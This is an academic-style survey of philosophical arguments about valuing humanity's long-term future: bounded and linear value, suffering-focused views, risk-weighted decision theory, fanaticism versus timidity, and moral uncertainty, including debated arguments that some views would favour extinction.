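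It is hard to be confident that the real chance is so small. Forethought expects some future actors to try to maximise the bad, though far fewer than try to maximise the good. It concludes that on this view one of the best things to do might be to promote human extinction. The view would then favour extinction over a common-sense utopia with even a tiny chance of becoming a vast hell, though it had seemed to protect common-sense utopia from reckless gambles.

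Someone could avoid this conclusion by raising the cap on good until it was as far from zero as the worst hell, but they would then lose their reason to refuse the standard gamble. They could also ignore very small probabilities, which has problems of its own, or argue that killing everyone would be wrong whatever the expected value. MacAskill mentions that extinction might not be better if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and were even more likely than us to create a hell. The remaining option is to cap bad as well.

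### Counting good and bad separately or together

Most futures would contain both happiness and suffering, so a bounded view also needs a rule for combining them. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, each measured in stars' worth. An amount of 1 on one side would exactly balance an amount of 1 on the other if there were no bounds. With the curve v(x) = x/(x + 0.25), we can count them separately,

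v(g) − v(b),

or we can count them together by applying the curve to the difference,

v(g − b), where v(−x) = −v(x).

The two rules can disagree a great deal:

| Good | Bad | Value if counted separately | Value if counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^18 + 1 | 10^18 | 0 | 0.80 |

If we count good and bad separately, a civilisation that uses one star in 10^22 for misery loses 80% of the achievable value. The same share of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent. If there is no limit on how much the bad can count, and each star of misery subtracts another 80%, two such stars make the future worse than extinction.

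Counting good and bad separately can also make a larger future worse than a smaller one with the same proportion of suffering. Suppose 1% of a civilisation's resources produce bad and the rest produce good. A civilisation the size of common-sense utopia scores 0.76, while one 20 times as large scores 0.54, because the good is already near its cap in the smaller civilisation and the bad can still increase a lot. Someone who counts this way should turn down the larger civilisation even if it is certain to succeed.

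Joint counting avoids this extreme sensitivity but leads to what Forethought calls scale tipping. A future with a million galaxies of misery and enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the value to 0.8, although almost nothing about the universe has changed. With a slightly lower half-way point, the same addition would make the future near-perfect. A defender of joint counting has to accept that so small a change can matter so much. If badness has no limit, they also face the argument for extinction.

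A limit on badness blocks that argument but causes trouble under both rules. Suppose a world already contains 100 stars of misery and nothing good. If we count goods and bads separately, extra suffering again counts for very little, so adding a million more such stars would be an improvement as long as we also added a thousandth of a common-sense utopia. If we count them together, we should take a 50–50 gamble between adding a million stars of misery and adding enough happiness to balance the original 100, because the gamble raises expected value from almost −1 to about −0.5.

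Forethought thinks the least implausible bounded view may be one that counts good and bad separately and puts no meaningful limit on how much the bad can count. On that view, a vast future is better than extinction only if it contains almost no suffering, and even a few threats, if carried out, could make it bad overall.

### Whether happiness can make up for extreme pain

Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how this follows from assumptions that many people find plausible, though he doesn't endorse the conclusion. There are two main premises:

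- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many happy lives we add, enough lives that are not worth living can outweigh them, even if each is only slightly bad.

The first step is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it weren't, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number k of slightly bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2k slightly bad ones, and ten billion at least as good as ten billion times k, which contradicts the first premise.

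If we add an enormous happy population along with enough slightly bad lives to outweigh it, the result is worse than adding nobody, by the second premise. If we then replace all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life, the result is worse still. So no number of happy lives, however good, can make up for adding one tortured life.

The argument also assumes transitivity, separability and comparability, meaning that we can compare any two populations. Anyone who caps the universe's total wellbeing already rejects separability, so they needn't accept the conclusion. Rejecting comparability helps less, because a weaker version of the argument still shows that no amount of happiness can make up for ten billion tortured lives. In common-sense utopia, ten billion lives would be one in every 500 million.

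Supporters sometimes appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this reaction is about complicity in wronging the child, not about whether the city's happiness outweighs the misery. He imagines a version in which the child lives in a distant country and the city doesn't use the child's suffering, but ending the suffering would destroy the city. He doesn't have the same reaction to this version. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that he keeps his intuition about a similar case after this kind of change.

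The most common objection is that the conclusion makes extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one tortured life. Mogensen replies on the view's behalf that the threshold for a tortured life could be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. He adds that a ranking of populations doesn't settle what we should do, because we may have other strong reasons to preserve humanity. He still expects many people to find the implications for extinction unacceptable.

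They can reject the first premise, but then they will probably have to accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Or they can reject the second premise and say that some lives are so good that they outweigh any number of slightly bad ones. This could weaken Tomasik's worry about spreading wild animals. A cod can produce a million or more young, and nearly all of them die early. Mogensen suggests that if such short lives are bad, they may be only slightly bad, so on this view the best human lives could outweigh all of them. But they would also have to accept that a few excellent lives could justify creating any number of lives not worth living.

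### Safer futures and cooperation

Suffering-focused ethics gives priority to reducing suffering, but it doesn't have to give suffering infinite weight. Someone who thinks it takes 1,000 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering would still welcome a future with ten billion happy beings for every equally unhappy one. They would mainly want to prevent futures with a much worse ratio.

Even the more pessimistic writers often prefer making the future safer to trying to prevent it. Tomasik thinks somebody will develop the technology for space settlement whatever its opponents do, and that stopping everyone would take extreme measures. Opponents would have only a tiny chance of getting everything they want, but a compromise could prevent a good part of the suffering they fear. He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better over time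 if both cooperate. In well-known computer tournaments of the game, the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating. A compromise would also help if Tomasik is wrong about space settlement, which he thinks has about a 30% chance of reducing suffering.

These reasons are mostly strategic, so they would lose much of their force if opponents of expansion could easily stop it. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that other people's values often have legitimacy too, a reason that would keep its force even then. It also argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving a utopia, because a utopia requires getting nearly everything right. Critics can accept this argument without accepting any suffering-focused theory.

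Tomasik would let others spread through space if they gave more weight to preventing suffering, for example by not spreading wildlife and not running simulations or subroutines that suffer. Most people who hope for a vast and happy civilisation could agree to this without giving up much, because few of them want it to contain these things.

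## Attitudes to risk and to tiny probabilities

Someone can agree that twenty utopias are worth exactly twenty times as much as one and still turn the gamble down because it is too risky. Everyday choices suggest that this needn't be a mistake. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, while at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers one more species on average, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

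### Giving bad outcomes more weight

In 2013, the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a theory that permits this kind of caution, called risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives the formula. List an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pₖ be the chance of getting xₖ or something better. The option's score is

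v(x₁) + Σ r(Pₖ) × (v(xₖ) − v(xₖ₋₁)),

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. We start with the value of the worst outcome, because we will get at least that much, and then add each possible improvement on it. The risk function r turns the chance of each improvement into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the score is just the expected value. If r(p) = p², a 10% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1%.

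With extinction at 0 and common-sense utopia at 1, the standard gamble now scores 0.1² × 20 = 0.2, so a cautious linear theorist should refuse it. The break-even probability is 22%, the same as on the square-root view, because 20p² is above 1 exactly when p × √20 is. For the same reason, the two views always agree about a choice between a sure thing and a gamble that leads to either a better future or extinction.

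The two views can disagree when part of the future is already safe. If the gamble has a 25% chance of success, it scores 1.25 and is worth taking on both views. Now suppose people first toss a coin. If it lands heads, they get common-sense utopia, and if it lands tails, they choose between utopia and the gamble. A plan to gamble on tails has a 62.5% chance of producing at least one utopia and a 12.5% chance of producing twenty, so it scores 0.625² + 0.125² × 19 = 0.69, less than the 1 that certain utopia scores. The cautious person should therefore plan not to gamble. But if the coin lands tails, she faces the original choice and should gamble after all. On the square-root view, gambling is better both before and after the toss.

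Her change of mind violates independence, but so do many people's choices in the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to an option with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs.

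Risk weighting explains the reluctance to gamble better than a fixed cap on value, which explains it at only one scale. If a probability p of a better outcome gets weight r(p) = p², a 10% chance of a civilisation twenty times as large, and otherwise nothing, is worth a fifth of the existing one, whatever its size. Knowing that aliens exist doesn't change the ranking. If they have 400 utopias, keeping the existing civilisation scores 401 and gambling scores 400.2.

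But however cautious people are, they can still be willing to stake everything on a large enough prize. With r(p) = p², someone should risk common-sense utopia for a civilisation 10^22 times as large if the chance of success is above 10^-11, or one in a hundred billion. The table gives break-even probabilities for several risk functions. Buchak has suggested that it is close to the limit of reasonable caution to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half. That means r(0.5) = 1/6, which is roughly the value given by r(p) = p^2.58.

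| Risk function | Break-even for 20 utopias | Break-even for 10^22 utopias |
|---|---|---|
| p (risk-neutral) | 5% | 1 in 10^22 |
| p^1.5 | 14% | 1 in 460 trillion |
| p² | 22% | 1 in 100 billion |
| p^2.58 | 31% | 1 in about 300 million |

Risk aversion does not remove the problem of the repeated gamble either. If the prize is 200 times the current civilisation instead of 20 times, a 10% chance of winning it scores 2 with r(p) = p², compared with 1 for keeping the current civilisation. Each further round doubles the score and cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was.

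### Whether caution favours extinction

Pettigrew argues that risk-averse longtermists should want to hasten extinction. In his model, the best future is a billion years in which ten billion people at a time live with extraordinary pleasure, and the worst is misery of the same length and intensity. The unit of value is one year of extraordinary pleasure for one person. The last column uses the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, a level of caution at which Sheila would prefer a guaranteed 36 species to an even chance of 100 or none.

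| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but after weighting it counts for only about a fifth as much. The weighting lowers the total from about 10^14 to about −10^12, so humanity's prospects have negative value on this measure.

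Pettigrew then compares two charities. One lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount. In both cases, the chances of the other futures change in proportion. By expected value, the first charity adds about a billion years of extraordinary life. By risk-weighted value, the second charity is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than the first.

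The result arises because a cautious risk function gives less weight to small chances of the best future and more weight to small chances of the worst. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of the best future counts as one in a trillion, while the same chance of the worst counts as about two in a million. Pettigrew finds that the ranking of the charities holds whatever the initial risk of extinction. But the ranking can reverse if art, science and other goods make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With r(p) = p^1.5, it reverses once these goods make the happy future about two and a half times as valuable. It can also reverse if the charities spend some of the money on making a good future more likely given survival.

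So far, the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the case of a climber who leads a roped group of eight and can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree on the odds and how good or bad each outcome would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because choices that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. If we apply the same principle to them, even someone who likes risk should support the second charity. Pettigrew isn't sure whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

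Mogensen objects that respect for other people's attitudes to risk doesn't support this calculation. In one of his examples, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function p², so the toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it. But it is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. Pettigrew applies risk weighting to the total, so his method favours the toss, against the wishes of both. He accepts such results, since any plausible way of pursuing the greatest total would favour an option that is certain to increase it.

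If we instead add up what each option is worth to each person, we can't rank options only by how good their outcomes are. People who might never exist also pose a problem, since on Mogensen's view they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but that leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future. Mogensen also considers working out each person's prospects given that a particular population exists, and then weighting the possible populations by risk. In his example, this method lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.55 when a person with a good life is added to one possible outcome and no one else is affected.

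Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, question whether we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They also argue that a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will exist, undermines the case for considering future people's attitudes. And they think we shouldn't work to hasten extinction even if strong risk aversion is justified.

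These replies do little to weaken Pettigrew's first argument, because someone can be cautious about the total without claiming to act on anyone's behalf. But that argument depends on the possibility of a vast and miserable future. Suppose survival leads either to common-sense utopia or to a hell twenty times as large. With r(p) = p², extinction is better if the chance of hell is above 2.4%, whereas the threshold for someone who is risk-neutral is 4.8%. If the secure future is in fact secure, a cautious person has no such reason to end it.

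### From a sure thing to a tiny chance

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem of tiny chances isn't peculiar to expected value or to risk weighting. Their example is the sequence of trades that MacAskill discusses in his draft on the Saturation View. Each trade multiplies the size of the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. If we start from common-sense utopia and ignore the limits of physics for now, the figures are:

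| Trades | Prize, in common-sense utopias | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 22 | 10^22 | 97.8% |
| 2,302 | 10^2,302 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks very good, but together they swap a guaranteed utopia for almost certain extinction. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that we must choose between three unattractive positions:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism: for any sure thing, however good, some large enough prize is worth pursuing instead, however small the chance of getting it.
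- Timidity: at some point, a slight drop in the chance of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
- Non-transitivity: each trade is an improvement, but the last option isn't better than the first.

If we are never timid, we can always find another trade worth making, and after enough small steps the chance is as low as we like. Transitivity then implies that the last option is better than the first, which is fanaticism. The argument holds for any size of step that still counts as slight, and it doesn't assume that we maximise expected value.

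In the universe we can reach, the trades would stop much sooner. The prize would fill all 10^22 or so stars after 22 trades, with a 97.8% chance of success. If each trade only doubled the prize, filling them would take 73 trades, and the chance of success would still be 93%. So a series of clearly good trades leads to a tiny chance of success only if prizes can grow far beyond that size, perhaps through better experiences or physics we don't yet know.

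### What timidity costs

Bounded value is the most natural reason for timidity, since a prize near the cap has little room to improve. Beckstead and Thomas describe several problems for timid views in general. One concerns prizes that are already unlikely. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can modify it to save 10,000 instead, but in one of every hundred cases where it would have worked, it malfunctions and saves only 999. This seems much better. Each further modification multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one life fewer in a malfunction, while the malfunction rate stays the same. After 1,000 rounds, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original machine was at least as good must reject at least one of these modifications.

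Timid views can also be extremely sensitive to distant lives. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that some number of good lives might exist in another galaxy, whatever we do. We can create lives in our own galaxy, or a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. In some such cases a timid view implies that the second option isn't better, even though it seems obviously better. This is because the extra lives would exist only if the distant ones did too. The implication holds even if the timidity comes from an attitude to risk rather than a cap on value.

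Being timid doesn't rule out betting on long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past lives were also wonderful, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy that hid a terrible history. The utopians can either slightly improve everyone's life or slightly improve a few people's lives, and the second option works only if the conspiracy is real. On a bounded view, if history was good, total value is already near its cap, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. Such a view can therefore favour trying to help the few, even though the conspiracy almost certainly didn't happen.

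### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Because of these problems, some philosophers accept fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts from a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first is certain to save someone from malaria. The second researches how to build computers from positronium, an exotic form of matter that should be common in the very distant future. The same donation to the second has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to fund the research even if the odds are one in 10^100, but thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

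One of his arguments uses what he calls scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply all the values in both by the same amount. A bounded view violates this principle, because making a prize larger adds little value near the cap. Those who reject fanaticism but keep scale independence must accept extreme sensitivity to small differences in probability. For some pair of probabilities, as close together as we like, they must hold that an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than an almost worthless prize at the higher one.

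Another argument concerns uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and our choice doesn't affect what exists elsewhere. Wilkinson shows that if the curve is wide enough, adding this uncertain value to both options can make a fanatical gamble stochastically dominate the sure thing, meaning that the gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching any given total. A direct calculation shows that the standard gamble also dominates the sure thing when the middle half of the curve is 24 utopias wide. Someone with r(p) = p² must then accept the gamble, because risk weighting respects stochastic dominance.

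Wilkinson takes this further with what he calls the Indology objection. Suppose the uncertainty is about lives in the ancient Indus Valley, and years of research could remove it. Whatever the researchers found, the cautious person would then refuse the gamble. Before the research, she has to accept it, even though she already knows she would refuse it afterwards. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational.

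The argument about the standard gamble requires that the value elsewhere could be negative without limit. If that value can't be below zero, the sure thing guarantees a total of at least one utopia and the gamble doesn't, so the gamble no longer dominates. But it is hard to be certain that distant suffering doesn't outweigh distant happiness.

Fanatical views lead to a similar inconsistency. Beckstead and Thomas show that on any such view, we can construct a version of the St. Petersburg game that is better than every one of its possible prizes. (They assume that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.) Suppose you have a ticket for one such game and can swap it for a ticket to an independent game with the same prizes and odds. The two tickets are equally good now, but you know that whatever prize the first ticket wins, you would rather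 have the second ticket than that prize. People who accept fanaticism can therefore predict that they will change their minds, just as people who reject it can.

Fanaticism also makes any chance of an infinite good better than any finite good, given that infinite goods are better than finite ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build an extremely good utopia, but if they are fanatical they will probably spend nearly everything looking for a way to get infinite value, even as they grow more certain that they will fail.

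### Ignoring very small probabilities

We could try to avoid this by ignoring possibilities that are unlikely enough. In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and several philosophers have since defended versions of the idea. A linear theorist who ignores probabilities below one in a million can refuse to stake common-sense utopia on a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^22 utopias, without capping value.

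One problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is how to divide up the outcomes. "Common-sense utopia" covers an enormous number of possible histories, and over five billion years each exact history is far less likely than one in a million. If we treat every history as a separate outcome, we have to ignore all of them, even when utopia is guaranteed. We could group histories instead, but then we need a reason to group them one way rather than another, because the grouping determines what we ignore.

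Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improvement they call tail discounting. We rank an option's outcomes by value, set aside the very worst and the very best, up to a small probability at each end, and compare options by the expected value of what remains. We use the extremes only to break ties. The ranking of options no longer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, but the cut-off still has strange effects. If it is one in 100,000, a prize with a chance just below that can never be better than a much smaller prize with a chance just above it. And if value has no cap, some prize is still worth risking everything for at a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, which is hardly less reckless than doing so at one in 100,000.

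Any particular cut-off is also hard to justify. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that no decision rule can require infinite precision, so a rule that lets us ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let us ignore those with a probability close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule can't require infinite precision either, so if we may ignore outcomes below some small probability, we may also ignore those below twice that, then three times, and eventually all outcomes.

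Bradley Monton, another defender of ignoring small probabilities, points out that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many independent gambles, because the results average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-billion bet to pay off. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so even very unlikely bets will pay off if enough people make them. This reply is weaker when everyone's survival depends on one decision, because humanity would have no later successes to offset its extinction. If many other civilisations were taking similar gambles, their successes could make up for our failure in the total, but that would be little comfort to people who value human culture for its own sake.

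The cut-off could also remove much of the case for longtermism. In Tarsney's model, the donation raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14, which is well below any cut-off mentioned here.

### Why a 10% chance is different

As MacAskill pointed out to Tyler John, ignoring small probabilities makes no difference to the standard gamble. Anyone who ignored 10% risks would also ignore most of the dangers that people take precautions against. Nor does Wilkinson's main reason for distrusting our intuitions about fanaticism apply here. His reason is that people handle small probabilities badly, but most of us have a much better idea of what a one-in-ten chance means. He cites evidence, for instance, that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

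The sequence of trades gives people little reason to accept the standard gamble. If we move from common-sense utopia to the gamble in ten equal steps, each step makes the prize 35% larger and the chance of getting it 21% smaller. Someone can reject such a step and still accept every trade that offers ten times as much for a 0.1% lower chance. Risk weighting with p² and the square-root view both imply this combination.

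Whether to take the standard gamble and whether to be fanatical are therefore separate questions, and views combine the answers in different ways:

| View | 10% chance of 20 utopias | 10% chance of 10^22 utopias | One-in-a-billion chance of 10^22 utopias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, risk-neutral | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Linear value, ignoring chances below one in a million | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
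| Linear value, r(p) = p² | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Square root of size, risk-neutral | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Linear value, r(p) = p², ignoring chances below one in a million | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Bounded value, x/(x + 0.25) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The middle column is the hardest case for a cautious linear theorist. With a risk function of the form p^k, refusing a 10% chance of 10^22 utopias requires a k above 22. That would give an even chance of an improvement a weight of less than one in four million, while Buchak considers one in six close to the limit of what is reasonable. Someone who finds this gamble as reckless as the standard one needs a reason to think that 10^22 utopias are worth less than ten times as much as one.

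## Choosing when unsure, and dividing resources between the two sides

None of the arguments so far is conclusive, so a reasonable person could give some credence to the linear view and some to bounded ones. When these views disagree about a gamble, she needs a way to choose. One method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. For each option, she multiplies how good it is on each view by her credence in that view, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to it.

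### Averaging over three views

Forethought gives an example with three kinds of utilitarianism, each with a credence of one third. Extinction is worth 0 on all three, and the best feasible future is worth 1. Common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 on the unbounded view but 0.8 on the other two, which both limit how good a future can be. One of these also limits how bad a future can be. The average value of common-sense utopia is

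(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.533.

So a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction breaks even when the chance of the best future is about 53%, and someone with these credences should refuse it at 10%. Even if the unbounded view valued common-sense utopia at one part in 10^22, the average would still be 0.533.

Forethought then compares two options that a civilisation might face. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the options have these expected values:

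| View | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The safety-focused option is better on two of the three views. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, uses the name My Favourite Option for the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, which here is the safety-focused one. But that rule ignores how much better or worse the option is on each view. The safety-focused option is better by only 0.17 on the view with limits in both directions, but worse by 0.55 on the unbounded view.

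### Finding a common scale

To take the stakes into account, we have to compare a unit of value on one view with a unit on another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't provide a way to do this. If we multiply every number on the unbounded view by a thousand, it still ranks all gambles the same way, but it counts for a thousand times as much in the average. An average of the raw numbers therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

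The calculation that gave 0.533 assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views. Forethought calls this choice arbitrary and describes several others. Range normalisation assumes the same of the gap between the worst and best feasible futures. Variance normalisation starts from a fixed probability distribution over outcomes, and assumes the same of the gap between an average outcome and one a standard deviation better.

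We can also compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the one without a lower limit both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. Its value is −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the other, so we multiply every number on the unbounded view by 10,000 to make them match. The two bounded views treat good futures identically, so we leave their numbers unchanged. On this joint scale, common-sense utopia has nearly the same value on all three views (1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others), but the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and only 1 on the others.

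The table compares the two options on each scale. Variance normalisation here assumes a 10% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest divided between extinction and the worst future. These figures are illustrative, and values can only be compared within a row because the units differ between rows.

| Scale | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option | Break-even chance of the best future against common-sense utopia |
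|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 53% |
| Worst to best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Variance, worst future 1% likely | 0.63 | 0.74 | 33% |
| Variance, worst future 0.1% likely | 0.66 | 0.08 | 33% |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 | 0.03% |

On the first scale, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, because the view with no lower limit contributes −999. On the pairwise scale, the same option is ten times as good as the safe one. Her credences and the options are the same in both cases.

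Forethought rejects any scale that depends on two fixed outcomes, such as extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. Anyone using those two outcomes to set the scale would have had to shrink the value of everything else on that view to compensate, so the view would have had less than a billionth of its former influence on ordinary decisions. It seems absurd for a view that values size to become almost irrelevant because astronomers discovered more galaxies.

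Variance normalisation looks better to Forethought because it doesn't give any view higher stakes in general than the others. On Forethought's own assumptions, the safe option comes out slightly ahead. But the table shows that this result depends heavily on the probability of the worst future. If such futures are very rare, they add little to the standard deviation on the view with no lower limit, so an option with a 10% chance of one is many standard deviations worse than average. Thinking that the worst futures are less likely in general can therefore make us more reluctant to take a particular risk of one.

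Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing value across theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory you have any credence in. Suppose you are evenly split between two views, and you will soon hear an argument that moves you to 60–40 one way or the other. You can then gain 1 unit on the view you favour but lose 10 units on the other. A method that gives both views equal stakes in every choice recommends accepting, whichever view you favour. But before you hear the argument, planning to refuse in either case is better on both views.

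If we fix the scale once for all possible outcomes, as Forethought recommends, this example no longer works. But we still have to choose the distribution, and people who disagree about the future may choose different ones.

### Why unbounded views tend to dominate

The gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, on both the variance scale and the pairwise scale. Forethought concludes that when all the options are better than extinction, unbounded views should usually account for most of the difference between those options.

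This doesn't automatically settle the standard gamble, because twenty utopias are a small prize compared with the best feasible future. On the pairwise scale, with the earlier curve x/(x + 0.25), the 20-fold future is worth 20 on the unbounded view and 0.988 on each of the other two. With equal credences, the 20-fold future averages 7.3 and common-sense utopia averages 0.87. The break-even probability is about 12%, so we should refuse, but by a narrow margin. We should accept if our credence in the unbounded view is above 41%.

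If the prize is larger, even a tiny credence in the linear view is enough to favor the gamble. Suppose we give that view a credence of one in a billion and otherwise believe that value is bounded. A 10% chance of 10^22 utopias is then worth 10^12 common-sense utopias on average, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of the same prize is worth 10,000. People often adopt a bounded view to avoid fanaticism, but if they have any doubt about it and use the pairwise scale, their choices will still be fanatical.

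We could avoid this by using a scale that limits every view's influence, but then we face the problem about the 1920s or the problem of choosing a distribution. We could also reject averaging and act on the view we find most plausible, but *Stratified Utopia* points out that someone with 51% credence in one view and 49% in another would then give the second no weight.

MacAskill mentions a different reply in a footnote. Before we knew anything about the world, supporters of unbounded views would have wanted the most influence in worlds where the most value, perhaps infinite value, was achievable. In exchange, they would have given up influence in worlds where less value was achievable, and ours may be one of those.

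*Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Dai, 2014) applies this idea to the moral parliament, a model in which delegates for different moral views vote on what to do. Suppose the reachable universe is equally likely to have 10^22 stars or 10^32, and the linear and bounded delegates each have half the votes in either case. If a share of the votes translates into the same share of the stars, the linear delegates would trade all their votes in the smaller universe for an extra one part in 20 billion of the larger one. The bounded delegates would lose very little by this trade, and would get to decide whether to gamble in the smaller universe. Since we seem to live in a universe of the smaller size, the bounded delegates should decide here.

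The argument gives the linear view less influence without lowering anyone's credence in it. But nobody made this deal, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a total utilitarian may see no reason to act as if somebody had. A total utilitarian who knows that only 10^22 stars are within reach gains nothing from votes in a universe that doesn't exist.

### Trade between people with different aims

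Averaging gives one answer for everything, but a civilisation can use different resources in different ways. People whose aims need few resources and people who want as much as possible can often both get nearly everything they want.

Many individuals have both kinds of aim. Economists call preferences quasilinear if the value of some goods levels off while another good keeps adding the same amount. Suppose someone spends x on her own life and y on making the universe larger and happier, and values the result at

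100 × ln(1 + x) + y.

If she has already spent x units on her own life, spending another adds 100/(1 + x), which is more than a unit spent on scale adds until x reaches 99. With 50 units of wealth, she spends everything on her own life. With a million, she spends 99 on her own life and 999,901 on scale. So while she is poor, she would gladly give up her claim to distant galaxies for a guaranteed good life, but once she is rich, she wants the galaxies too. MacAskill makes the related point that bargaining now could satisfy such people with few resources, but bargaining after they have become very rich could not.

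People can also trade for moral reasons, without having to change each other's minds. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. If Annie stops littering and Bob starts recycling in return, both think this moral trade makes the world better.

On a larger scale, Forethought imagines that most people think common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. The total utilitarians would give up only one of 20 billion galaxies, and the majority would get hundreds of billions of times as many stars as common-sense utopia needs.

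Both groups may be able to use the same resources. If hedonists care only about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom, the two groups can create beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls such aims resource-compatible.

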